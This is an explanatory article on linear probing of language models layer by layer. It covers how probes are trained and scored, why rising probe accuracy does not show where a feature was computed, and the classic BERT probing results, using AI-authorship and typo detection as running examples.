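# What layer-by-layer linear probes show about when a language model registers AI authorship and typos

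## What is a linear probe, and how is a layer-by-layer curve made?

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the internal numbers of a neural network to test whether a simple rule can recover some property of the input from them. The network itself stays fixed during this training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general scheme, in which a model turns an input into intermediate representations and a separate classifier maps the representations at one layer to a property, such as a word's part of speech. Repeating this at every layer and plotting probe performance against layer number gives a curve called a depth profile. Researchers often read this curve as showing what the network computes and at which layer.

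### From a text to its activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A misspelled word often breaks into more tokens than the correct spelling does, and into less common ones. The model then looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen.

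Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: the vector at one position can take in material from all earlier positions in the text, and from none of the later ones. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write both steps as additions. If h(i, l) stands for the vector at position i after layer l, and h(i, 0) for the embedding, then

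m(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + attention output

h(i, l) = m(i, l) + feed-forward output

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the last vector at a position is therefore the sum of one embedding, 96 attention outputs and 96 feed-forward outputs, or 193 terms in total. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

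The vector at one position after one layer is an activation. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses Llama-3-8B, an open model whose activations have 4,096 numbers each. A 200-token text passing through the model's 32 layers produces 6,400 activations, or about 26 million numbers. Hardly any of these numbers mean anything to a person reading them one by one, so researchers train a classifier on them.

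### Training the probe

Suppose the property is authorship: did a human or an AI write the text? The procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect texts and label each one, 1 for AI-written and 0 for human-written.
2. Run every text through the frozen model (none of its weights change) and save the activations after layer l.
3. Choose a read position, so that each text contributes a single vector h.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from h.
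5. Score the fitted probe on texts that played no part in the fitting.
6. Go to the next layer and start again with a new probe.

Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026), in *Seeing in Pangram Space*, did this to their own company's AI-text detector, a language model that the company had fine-tuned to tell AI writing from human writing. They fitted a probe at every even-numbered layer, using vectors of 5,120 numbers. Of their 500 texts, half of them human, they used 400 to train the probes and the other 100 to test them. The probes in such a series share no weights. Each is fitted separately to its own layer, so the rule at layer 10 may be completely different from the rule at layer 12.

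Many studies, including that of Quaremba and colleagues, train the probe on activations at the last token, because attention only runs backwards and so only the last position can draw on the whole text. The main alternative is pooling, which combines the activations of many tokens into one vector, usually by averaging. In *Represented but misread*, a study of how language models judge the authorship of German texts, Laubrock (2026) trained probes at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and for some analyses also on the average over the text.

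This choice can change the start of a curve even when the network stays the same. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position reflects only the last token. If every text ends in a full stop, a probe on that vector can't tell the texts apart and scores at chance. The average of all the embeddings at the same depth roughly reflects which words the text contains, and that can be enough to separate two kinds of writing. Laubrock used a probe on this average as a baseline, to find out how much of the performance at later layers came from the network's processing.

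The regression itself is short:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. The probe measures how far along that direction a text lies and separates the classes at one threshold, so it cannot learn a rule such as "AI if exactly one of these two numbers is high". A property is linearly readable if such a probe can recover it on held-out data. This is a narrower claim than saying that the property is present in the activations, and it leaves open whether the network uses it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains probes to detect errors and makes them linear because a linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two groups.

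Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise a loss over the N training texts:

Loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is the cross-entropy, which grows quickly when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The last term is the L2 penalty, the squared size of the weights multiplied by a constant λ, which discourages large weights. The penalty is useful because a probe can have far more adjustable numbers than training texts. A probe on the detector that Masrour and colleagues studied has 5,121 adjustable numbers and only 400 training texts, so a linear rule can usually fit any labels, even random ones. How much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself is a separate problem, called probe capacity. Quaremba and colleagues reduced the number of adjustable numbers further by first reducing each activation to 100 numbers, its coordinates along the directions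 in which the training activations vary most. They got nearly the same performance without this step.

The loss is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Two researchers who use the same activations, labels and λ should therefore get the same probe, which wouldn't be guaranteed if the probe were itself a neural network.

Researchers often hold texts back by cross-validation. They split the data into several parts, called folds, train the probe on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been used for testing. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* reports the mean and spread of its scores across the folds. Laubrock uses ten folds and keeps each human article in the same fold as all the AI versions made from it, so that the probe cannot raise its score by recognising the topic. Laubrock also repeats the procedure with shuffled labels. If the probe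 still scores above chance, that is a sign that something is wrong with the set-up.

### Scoring the probe

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. Chance is 0.5 when the two classes are equally large, but accuracy can be misleading when they are not. Laubrock's collection of chat messages had 239 AI texts out of 300, so labeling every text "AI" would give about 80% accuracy.

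AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly drawn AI text higher than a randomly drawn human text. Chance is 0.5 regardless of the proportion of AI to human texts, and 1.0 means that every AI text scores higher than every human text.

The third measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from the psychology of perception and gives the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, with chance at 0. Laubrock computes it from the AUC:

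d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where z turns a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. So the measure spreads out differences that the AUC squeezes together near the top of its range, though only up to a point. Laubrock caps the AUC according to the number of texts in the smaller class, and with 100 texts in each class d′ can go no higher than 3.64. A negative d′ means that the scores put the classes in the wrong order.

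A layer-by-layer curve can also be drawn without training anything. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) compares clean and misspelled Korean inputs at every layer by dividing the squared distance between their average activations by the spread within the two groups. This ratio is closely related to d′, but it includes the spread in every direction, while a probe can find the one direction that best separates the classes.

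The onset layer of any of these curves is the first layer where the score exceeds its baseline by a stated amount. It depends on the amount chosen and is affected by noise in the scores. With 100 test texts, an accuracy of about 0.8 is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, so a rise of two or three points from one layer to the next is very little evidence of a real difference.

### Where the method came from

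In language research, Belinkov traces the practice of training classifiers on a model's representations to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. Those embeddings gave each word one fixed vector, so there were no layers to plot results across. The layer-by-layer version owes most to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image classifiers. They wanted to see what role each layer plays, follow how training progresses and diagnose networks that fail. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings in many places at once without affecting what they measure.

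Alain and Bengio's best-known curve comes from ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the held-out images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell after almost every later block, reaching 31% after the sixteenth and last. Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose a problem in a 128-layer network they had built, which was far too deep for its simple task of recognising handwritten digits and had a shortcut past the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that the first half had remained useless.

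Alain and Bengio point out that a layer computes its output from its input, so it cannot add information about the original image that the layer below lacked. Later layers can, however, put that information into a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same data printed as raw computer code, which holds the same information but doesn't let a person quickly recognize the lion. A rising curve therefore shows that a property has become easier for a linear rule to detect. Even untrained layers can have this effect. In a small digit classifier with random weights, the probe error fell from 8% to 2%. In a language model, a single read position can also gain information at higher layers, because attention brings it in from other positions.

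Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same categories that the networks had learned to predict. Training pushes the last layer of such a network to make those categories linearly separable, so it is not so surprising that the probes improved smoothly towards the output, although Alain and Bengio were struck by how regular the improvement was. An ordinary language model, by contrast, learns to predict the next token. That objective doesn't require AI authorship or typos to become linearly readable at any particular depth, so the curves for these properties could take almost any shape.

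### Two curves that seem to be the wrong way round

Imagine two layer-by-layer curves on the same axes. The first is for a probe that detects AI authorship. It is well above chance within the first few layers, rises a little more and stays high. The second is for a probe that separates texts with typos from texts without them. It stays at chance through most of the network and rises only in the last few layers.

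Measurements support the first sketch. Masrour and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.83 after layer 2 of their detector, and Quaremba and colleagues find that human and AI texts overlap in the first layer of Llama-3-8B but separate by layer 6. The typo curve has much less evidence behind it and still needs checking. Late jumps do occur elsewhere. *Dyslexify* (2025) trained probes at every layer of a family of image models and found that a word written on top of a picture became readable fairly suddenly, in the second half of the network, while the object in the picture became readable gradually. But those probes tested for the word itself, not for a spelling mistake. For errors in text, *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) found no common depth. Its classifiers, which were not linear, detected grammatical errors best at layer 1 of one model, in the middle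 layers of a second and in the top layers of a third.

The two curves are puzzling because most people would expect typos to register before authorship. A typo is a surface feature, already present in the tokens before the first layer, while authorship seems to require a judgement about the text as a whole. Older probing work on the language model BERT, which Ferrando and colleagues summarise, also found simpler grammatical properties earlier in the network than properties closer to meaning, which suggests that spelling should come first.

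Taken at face value, the two curves suggest that the network identifies who wrote the text first and registers the typos last. Testing this interpretation requires knowing whether a rise in a probe's score marks the layer where the network computes something, whether the two probes had comparable texts and equally hard tasks, and whether anything later in the network depends on what the probes found.

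## Does a rise in probe accuracy mean that the layer computed the feature?

A rise in probe accuracy shows only in a narrow sense that the layer computed the feature. If a probe scores 60% after layer 9 and 90% after layer 10, layer 10 has probably made the feature easier for a linear rule to pick out. But the network may have carried the same information all along, and layer 10 may only have copied it from somewhere else. Researchers often infer more than this. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) subtracts each layer's probe accuracy from the next layer's and calls the difference the "incremental layer contribution". *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) takes a high probe score for the final answer at some layer as a sign that the reasoning is complete there.

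A sentence such as "the network detects typos at layer 28" can mean any of four things:

- **Presence:** the activations at layer 28 contain enough information to tell which texts have typos.
- **Linear readability:** a linear probe can recover this from the activation at the chosen read position.
- **Origin:** layer 28 made the feature readable there.
- **Use:** something later in the network depends on it.

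A linear probe tests whether a feature can be read linearly from a layer's activations. High accuracy implies that the activations contain information about the feature, but they may also contain it when accuracy is low, in a form the probe can't read. We have to compare the layer with those below it to find out where the information originated, and run causal tests to find out whether the model uses it. These tests change the activations and measure what happens to the output.

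### Why a later layer cannot hold more information about the text

Information theory measures presence by mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. With equal numbers of AI and human texts, H(Y) for the authorship label is one bit. The definition assumes an observer with unlimited computing power who makes the best possible use of X.

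Alain and Bengio's point that a layer cannot add information about its input follows from the data processing inequality, which states that for any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

In a transformer, this applies to all token positions taken together, because the activations after layer 10 are a fixed function of those after layer 9, and so on back to the tokens. A middle layer therefore can't add information about the input that earlier layers lacked. The weights contain a lot that the network learned in training, perhaps including what AI prose tends to look like. But they are the same for every text, so they are part of the function t and add no information about a particular text.

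Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the data-processing inequality to BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences, which is very likely, and proved that its vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They concluded that testing whether the vectors contain this information makes little sense, because the answer is known in advance.

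In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for GPT-type models. With probability one over the random starting weights, a trained model gives any two different prompts different activations at the last position. They also compared the last-position activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pair at any layer of the models they tested. From the activations of a single layer of GPT-2 Small, they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error. A text with "recieve" in it therefore remains distinguishable from the same text with "receive" at every layer, so a plot of whether information about the typo is present would be flat across layers.

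Most probes, however, receive only one token position, and attention can add information to that position from others. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, since the information was already in the network.

In principle, this growth could end very early. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the last-position activations of different prompts already differed after layer 1. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was only 0.001 apart at that layer, compared with 0.620 at the last layer. With unlimited precision, a difference of 0.001 is enough to tell two prompts apart, but a probe trained on a few hundred texts probably couldn't use it.

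### An example with two numbers

Let a and b be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y = a XOR b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a belongs to one token and b to the next, and the probe reads the second token's position. Attention copies a to that position, and later a feed-forward network adds the product ab.

| Stage | Numbers at the read position | Information about y at the read position | Information about y at both positions together | Accuracy of a linear probe |
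|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | b | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| After attention | a, b | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| After the feed-forward network | a, b, ab | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

At the start, b alone gives no clue about y, because a could still be either value. Once a has arrived, the two numbers settle y completely, but logistic regression can't make use of them. The weights that minimise its loss are all zero, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 in each of the four cases. (A straight line can put three of the four cases on the correct side. Minimising the cross-entropy doesn't lead to such a line, and no line gets all four right.)

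The product changes this because

y = a + b − 2ab

The expression a + b − 2ab is 0 when a and b are both 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. It is linear in a, b and ab, so the probe now gets every case right. But ab adds no information, because it can be calculated from a and b.

If the copying happens at layer 3 and the multiplication at layer 20, the probe stays at chance until layer 20, even though its read position has contained enough information to determine the answer since layer 3. The jump in accuracy marks a real computation rather than the arrival of the information.

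Something very similar happens in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A disc's color is the XOR of which player's turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the accuracy of linear probes at each of the eight layers. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", accuracy was 75.7% at the first layer and 74.9% at the last. On the same activations, with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", it rose from 90.8% to 99.5%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) was the first to show that the network encodes the board relative to the current player.

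A researcher who had only the black-and-white curve would probably conclude that no layer does anything with the board. Even the 75% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on which player had placed each disc, leaving out the later flips that change a disc's colour. These classifiers reached 80%, compared with 74% for the linear black-and-white probe that Garg examined.

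### Usable information

If mutual information can't rise, what does a rising curve measure? Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that a network might make information easier to extract, but thought that hardly anyone had defined this properly. The possible exception they named was Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who limit the observer to a set V of permitted prediction rules. The remaining uncertainty about Y is then the average loss of the best rule in that set:

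H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log f[X](Y) ]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the rule f assigns to the correct label after receiving X. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that the rules may approach without reaching.) The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the loss of the best rule that ignores X.

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible rule. If V contains only linear rules with a sigmoid, the cross-entropy of a linear probe on held-out texts estimates H_V(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains when the best rule in V predicts it from X. In the XOR example, the information a linear rule can use at the read position rises from 0 bits to 1 bit when the network adds the product.

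Computation can therefore create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with an opponent's plans as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. A reader without that power can learn almost nothing from the message until somebody decrypts it.

The curve depends on V, so a nonlinear probe could show an earlier rise, though it might also learn more of the task by itself. The L2 penalty can also change the curve, even among linear probes. In a toy network described in *Compressed Computation* (2025), both a single input feature and the XOR of two features were linearly readable, but reading the XOR took much larger weights. The penalty makes such a feature harder to recover, so a large λ could make its onset layer later.

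Probe accuracy can rise at a layer that did not compute the feature. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so a rise at a fixed read position must come from that update, apart from noise in the scores. The update might contain a newly computed feature, like the product ab. It might also copy the feature from another position, where a probe could have read it many layers earlier. Or it might cancel unrelated variation that had obscured the feature, without adding any information about the feature itself.

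*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) gets closer to the layer's own contribution by training probes on the update instead of on the whole activation:

Δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l

This removes much of what was already in the residual stream, but it still doesn't fully test whether a feature originated in that layer, because a layer can write a feature that was already readable in its input.

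### What a layer adds beyond a baseline

A simpler way to give a layer credit is to compare it with the embeddings, usually by training one probe on each and subtracting the embeddings' score from the layer's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a flaw in this subtraction. A layer might encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the embeddings, and the subtraction would give a negative number even though the layer contains exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

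Their solution is to give the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives B joined to the layer's activation φ(X), and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. If the score is the negative cross-entropy, the difference between the two estimates

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

This is the usable information that the layer adds to the baseline. Dropping information that the baseline still contains does not lower the layer's score.

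Hewitt and colleagues tried this on two language models, with the embeddings as B. In ELMo, which has two layers above its embeddings, plain subtraction showed information about coarse parts of speech falling from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing it fell from 0.22 to 0.20, half as much. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers, part-of-speech information appeared to decay towards the output when measured by plain subtraction. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embeddings decays, while the part that depends on context lasts into much deeper layers. The correction made less difference to the results for grammatical relations between words, and none to the trends for named entities and sentiment.

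The same calculation would help with AI authorship. If B is the average embedding, which is Laubrock's baseline, the conditional score at layer 2 would isolate the information that the first two layers add beyond word choice.

The baseline can also come from the text alone, without a language model. Garg did this for published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, while simple classifiers using short sequences of characters or words from the same conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the probe accuracies can't show whether the model had inferred anything about its users.

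### Equal scores from different directions

A flat stretch in probe accuracy is ambiguous too, because each layer gets its own probe. Suppose a network stores authorship in the first number of the activation at layer 5 and in the second number at layer 15. The probes trained at those two layers would use different numbers and score equally well. The accuracy curve would be flat even though the layers in between had moved the feature to a different direction.

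In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Gemma-3-27B. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks, calculated from the choices how much it favoured each task, and trained linear probes to predict these values. At layer 2 the predictions already correlated with the actual values at about 0.6, and the correlation rose smoothly to a plateau of a little over 0.8 around layers 26 to 35. But the weight vectors from the early layers were nearly at right angles to those from the late layers, and the early probes predicted poorly when applied to late activations. Reporting layer 2 as the onset would correctly describe when a linear probe could read the preference, but it would be quite misleading about when the direction found at layer 30 formed.

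But comparing weight vectors can mislead, because a probe's weights needn't point in the direction in which the classes differ. A probe can give weight to a number just because it helps to cancel noise in another number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measured this for 150 probes on two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the direction of the class difference was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

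Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, avoids the problem by computing a direction at each layer as the difference between the two classes' average activations. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, Henry compared the directions at the beginning and end of the range of layers around a peak in class separation. The mean cosine was 0.285. Estimation error alone would have left it at about 0.970, so the direction does change. Henry takes the absolute value of each cosine, so a complete reversal would look like no change.

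The more direct test is to train a probe at one layer and apply it, without retraining, at another. If the AUC is about as high as at the original layer, the probe's direction still separates the classes. An AUC near 0.5 means that it no longer does, and an AUC clearly below 0.5 means that the classes still differ along that direction but in reverse order. AUC suits this test better than accuracy because a layer may shift all its activations by the same amount, which can push every text over the probe's threshold without changing the order of their scores.

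Results can also depend on which layer the probe comes from. In neural networks for tabular data, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that probes worked better on later layers than on earlier ones. The paper interprets this as later layers keeping earlier features and adding new ones.

### Greek word order

Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) used this test on word order in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*. Greek marks subjects and objects with word endings, so a writer can change their order without changing the meaning. In the Greek for "the teacher that the student likes is leaving", the middle part can be either "the student likes" (the standard, or canonical, order) or "likes the student". The researchers generated 128 such sentences from templates, with the same words in both versions of each pair, and ran them through three language models adapted to Greek.

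For each sentence and layer, the researchers summarised the activations after the word for "that" with four statistics (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) and fitted a logistic regression probe to these statistics rather than to the activations themselves. In the main model, Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, the probes could decode the word order from the early layers on. Their scores peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards chance. One might conclude from this curve alone that the network detects the word order and later discards it.

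Zacharopoulos and colleagues then trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each of layers 0 to 19. The AUC was significantly below 0.5 over a continuous run of early layers. In the separate probes for each layer, the coefficients changed sign around layer 22, so the same statistics that indicated the unusual order before that layer indicated the canonical order after it. They conclude that the late layers recode the word order towards the canonical form rather than simply losing it.

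The late probe classified 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences as canonical, but it also classified 98.0% of the canonical sentences that way. It put nearly everything in one class and was right 49.3% of the time, so the 99.3% figure, which the paper reports first, is weaker evidence than it seems. A general shift in the four statistics between early and late layers could produce the same result.

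The AUC below 0.5 is better evidence of a reversal, since a uniform shift doesn't change the order of the sentences. The same pattern appeared in a larger set of 1,024 sentences and in the two other models. But the late-layer probes perform close to chance, so their coefficients are based on a weak signal. The probes also use only four statistics, which probably vary together, so a coefficient's sign can flip because the probe is cancelling noise. The reversal in these statistics still seems fairly well supported, but there is much less support for the claim that the network turns unusual sentences into canonical ones. The researchers say that establishing that claim would take an intervention on the late layers.

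### Falling curves

A fall in probe accuracy is as easy to over-interpret as a rise. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use the activations of Llama-3-8B to predict whether a statement is true. They work best in the middle of the network, with 94% accuracy at layer 12. In later layers, according to the paper, the information is either lost or no longer linearly separable.

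The result of Nikolaou and colleagues makes it unlikely that the information is lost outright. If the last-position activation still identifies the whole prompt, it also identifies the statement, so anything an ideal observer could infer from the text about the statement's truth is still available. Linear readability can fall for other reasons. Later layers may encode the feature in a form that needs a nonlinear rule, or add so much other material that the feature is hard to find with a limited number of training texts. A probe at a single position can also fail because the feature is now easier to read at another position. A fall may also affect only the part of a feature that the embeddings contained from the start, as the RoBERTa result shows.

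This makes "incremental layer contribution" an awkward name. In the models of *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, probe accuracy typically peaks at intermediate layers and then declines, so the later layers have negative contributions. Those layers may still be doing useful work that makes the probed label harder for a linear probe to read. Accuracy can also fall before a late rise. For example, a typo might be readable at its own token in the embeddings, hard to read there in the middle layers, and readable again near the output. A probe given only the last position would show only the final rise.

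## In what order do surface, grammatical and meaning-related features become readable?

The expectation that typos should become readable early comes mainly from probing studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Those studies found surface features easiest to read in the lower layers, grammar in the middle layers and meaning in the higher layers. The surface-feature finding has held up better than the rest, but it is based on two features, sentence length and word content, which are not much like typos.

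### Ten probing tasks

Much of this work uses tasks from *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all taken from a collection of books. Two of the tasks concern surface features. In one, the probe sorts sentences into six classes by length, and in the other it identifies which of 1,000 fairly common words a sentence contains.

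Three tasks concern syntax. The probe has to detect whether two neighbouring words have changed places ("What you are doing out there?"), estimate how many levels the sentence's grammatical tree has, or name the sequence of phrases at the top of that tree. The remaining five tasks count as semantic. The probe has to identify the tense of the main verb, whether the verb's subject is singular or plural, whether its object is singular or plural, whether another noun or verb has replaced the original one, or whether two joined clauses have changed places.

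Conneau and colleagues studied older kinds of network that turn a whole sentence into one vector, and they did not compare layers. They used "surface", "syntactic" and "semantic" to label groups of tasks, not layers, and acknowledged that the boundary between the syntactic and semantic groups was somewhat arbitrary.

Some of the semantic tasks need very little processing. A probe on the average of the word embeddings identified the tense correctly in 89.1% of sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. This works because most sentences stick to one tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. AI authorship could similarly be readable from the words alone.

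### The order in BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained probes for the same ten tasks at each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. The probes read a special marker that precedes every text. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, unlike in GPT-type models, so even this first position can draw on the whole sentence. The table gives the probes' accuracies in percent, next to the score that Conneau and colleagues report for always choosing the most common class.

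| Task | Group | Commonest class | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 20.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Word content | surface | 0.5 | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Tree depth | syntactic | 17.9 | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Top phrases | syntactic | 5.0 | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Swapped words | syntactic | 50.0 | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
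| Tense | semantic | 50.0 | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Subject number | semantic | 50.0 | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Object number | semantic | 50.0 | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Replaced word | semantic | 50.0 | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 50.0 | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

The best layer averages 3.5 for the surface tasks, 7.3 for the syntactic tasks and 8.6 for the semantic ones. Surface features clearly peak first. The gap between the syntactic and semantic tasks is much less convincing, because it shrinks to less than half a layer without the replaced-word task. The best layer can also be uninformative when accuracy barely changes between layers. Accuracy for tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, so its peak at layer 9 is probably noise.

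The order also looks different if we compare where the curves start instead of where they peak. After layer 1, the probe already gets the tense right for 82.2% of sentences but identifies the word in only 24.9%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since guessing does far better on tense, but tense is evidently a semantic feature that can be read this early.

The word-content score starts low because the probe reads from a marker that is the same in every sentence. The rise from 24.9% to 69.8% over the first four layers mostly reflects attention bringing information about the words to that marker. A typo probe that reads from a single position could show a similar delay.

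Probe accuracy for sentence length falls steeply in the upper layers, apparently because of training. When Jawahar and colleagues probed a BERT with random weights, accuracy was 91.9% at layer 1 and still 90.9% at layer 12. They suggest that a trained model stores more complex information at the expense of basic surface features. Conneau and colleagues had earlier found that their translation models' vectors also became less informative about sentence length during training.

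Of the ten tasks, the one with swapped words is closest to a typo, because it exchanges neighbouring words much as "teh" exchanges neighbouring letters. Its curve starts at chance, reaches 74.4% at layer 4 and peaks at layer 9, unlike the curve of a surface feature. Each word in the altered sentence is normal and only the sequence is odd, so the probe needs information about which sequences are normal. In tests by Conneau and colleagues, a simple classifier scored at chance using single-word statistics and only 63.8% using word pairs. Typos may well be similar, since each piece of a misspelled word can be an ordinary token.

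The BERT results fit two patterns equally well: typos could be readable in the first layer or two, or become more readable through the lower and middle layers. The results give no reason to expect typos to become readable only near the output.

### Learned layer weights and gains from adding layers

The other classic result comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). The pipeline is the sequence of steps in older language software, which first labelled each word's part of speech, then worked out the grammatical structure, and then dealt with meaning. The study used eight tasks, including parts of speech, phrases, grammatical relations between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Its probes received the vectors of the relevant words instead of one vector for the whole sentence.

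They did not simply train one probe per layer, because the information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, and later layers may discard it. Their first measure uses a single probe that can draw on all layers. The probe's input for the word at position i is a weighted sum,

h(i) = γ Σ s(l) · h(i, l)

where the weights s(l) are positive and add up to 1, and γ is an overall scale. Training sets the weights together with the rest of the probe, so a large s(l) means that the probe found layer l useful. The average depth of the weights, which Tenney and colleagues call the centre of gravity, is Σ l · s(l).

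The second measure uses a series of probes. The first receives only the embeddings, the next also receives layer 1, the next also layer 2, and so on. The gain from layer l is

Δ(l) = Score(l) − Score(l − 1)

and the expected layer is the average depth of the gains:

Expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Suppose a task scores 60 on the embeddings, 80 once the probe can also use layer 1, 85 with layer 2 and 90 with layer 3. The gains are 20, 5 and 5, so the expected layer is (20 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 3) / 30 = 1.5. The calculation leaves out the initial 60 points, so the expected layer describes only the cases that the probe could not get right from the embeddings alone. A typo that it could recognise from the embeddings would not affect the result. For parts of speech, this excludes most cases, because the probe gets 89% of the labels right before the first layer.

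On both measures, tasks in the 24-layer BERT-large followed the order expected from the traditional pipeline: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles, coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order. But individual tasks appeared at very different depths on the two measures. In BERT-large, the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that shallow statistics are enough to classify many cases early, while harder cases need later layers. The largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that improved performance.

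The order was also an average over many sentences, and individual sentences could differ from it. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified Toronto as the thing that got smoked, so the semantic role came before the final label for the name. For two of the semantic tasks, the weights were close to uniform across layers, so those features had no particular location in the network.

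### Challenges to the pipeline

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined both BERT studies and found no conclusive support for dividing the layers into surface, syntactic and semantic ones. They looked at token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers, and argued that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

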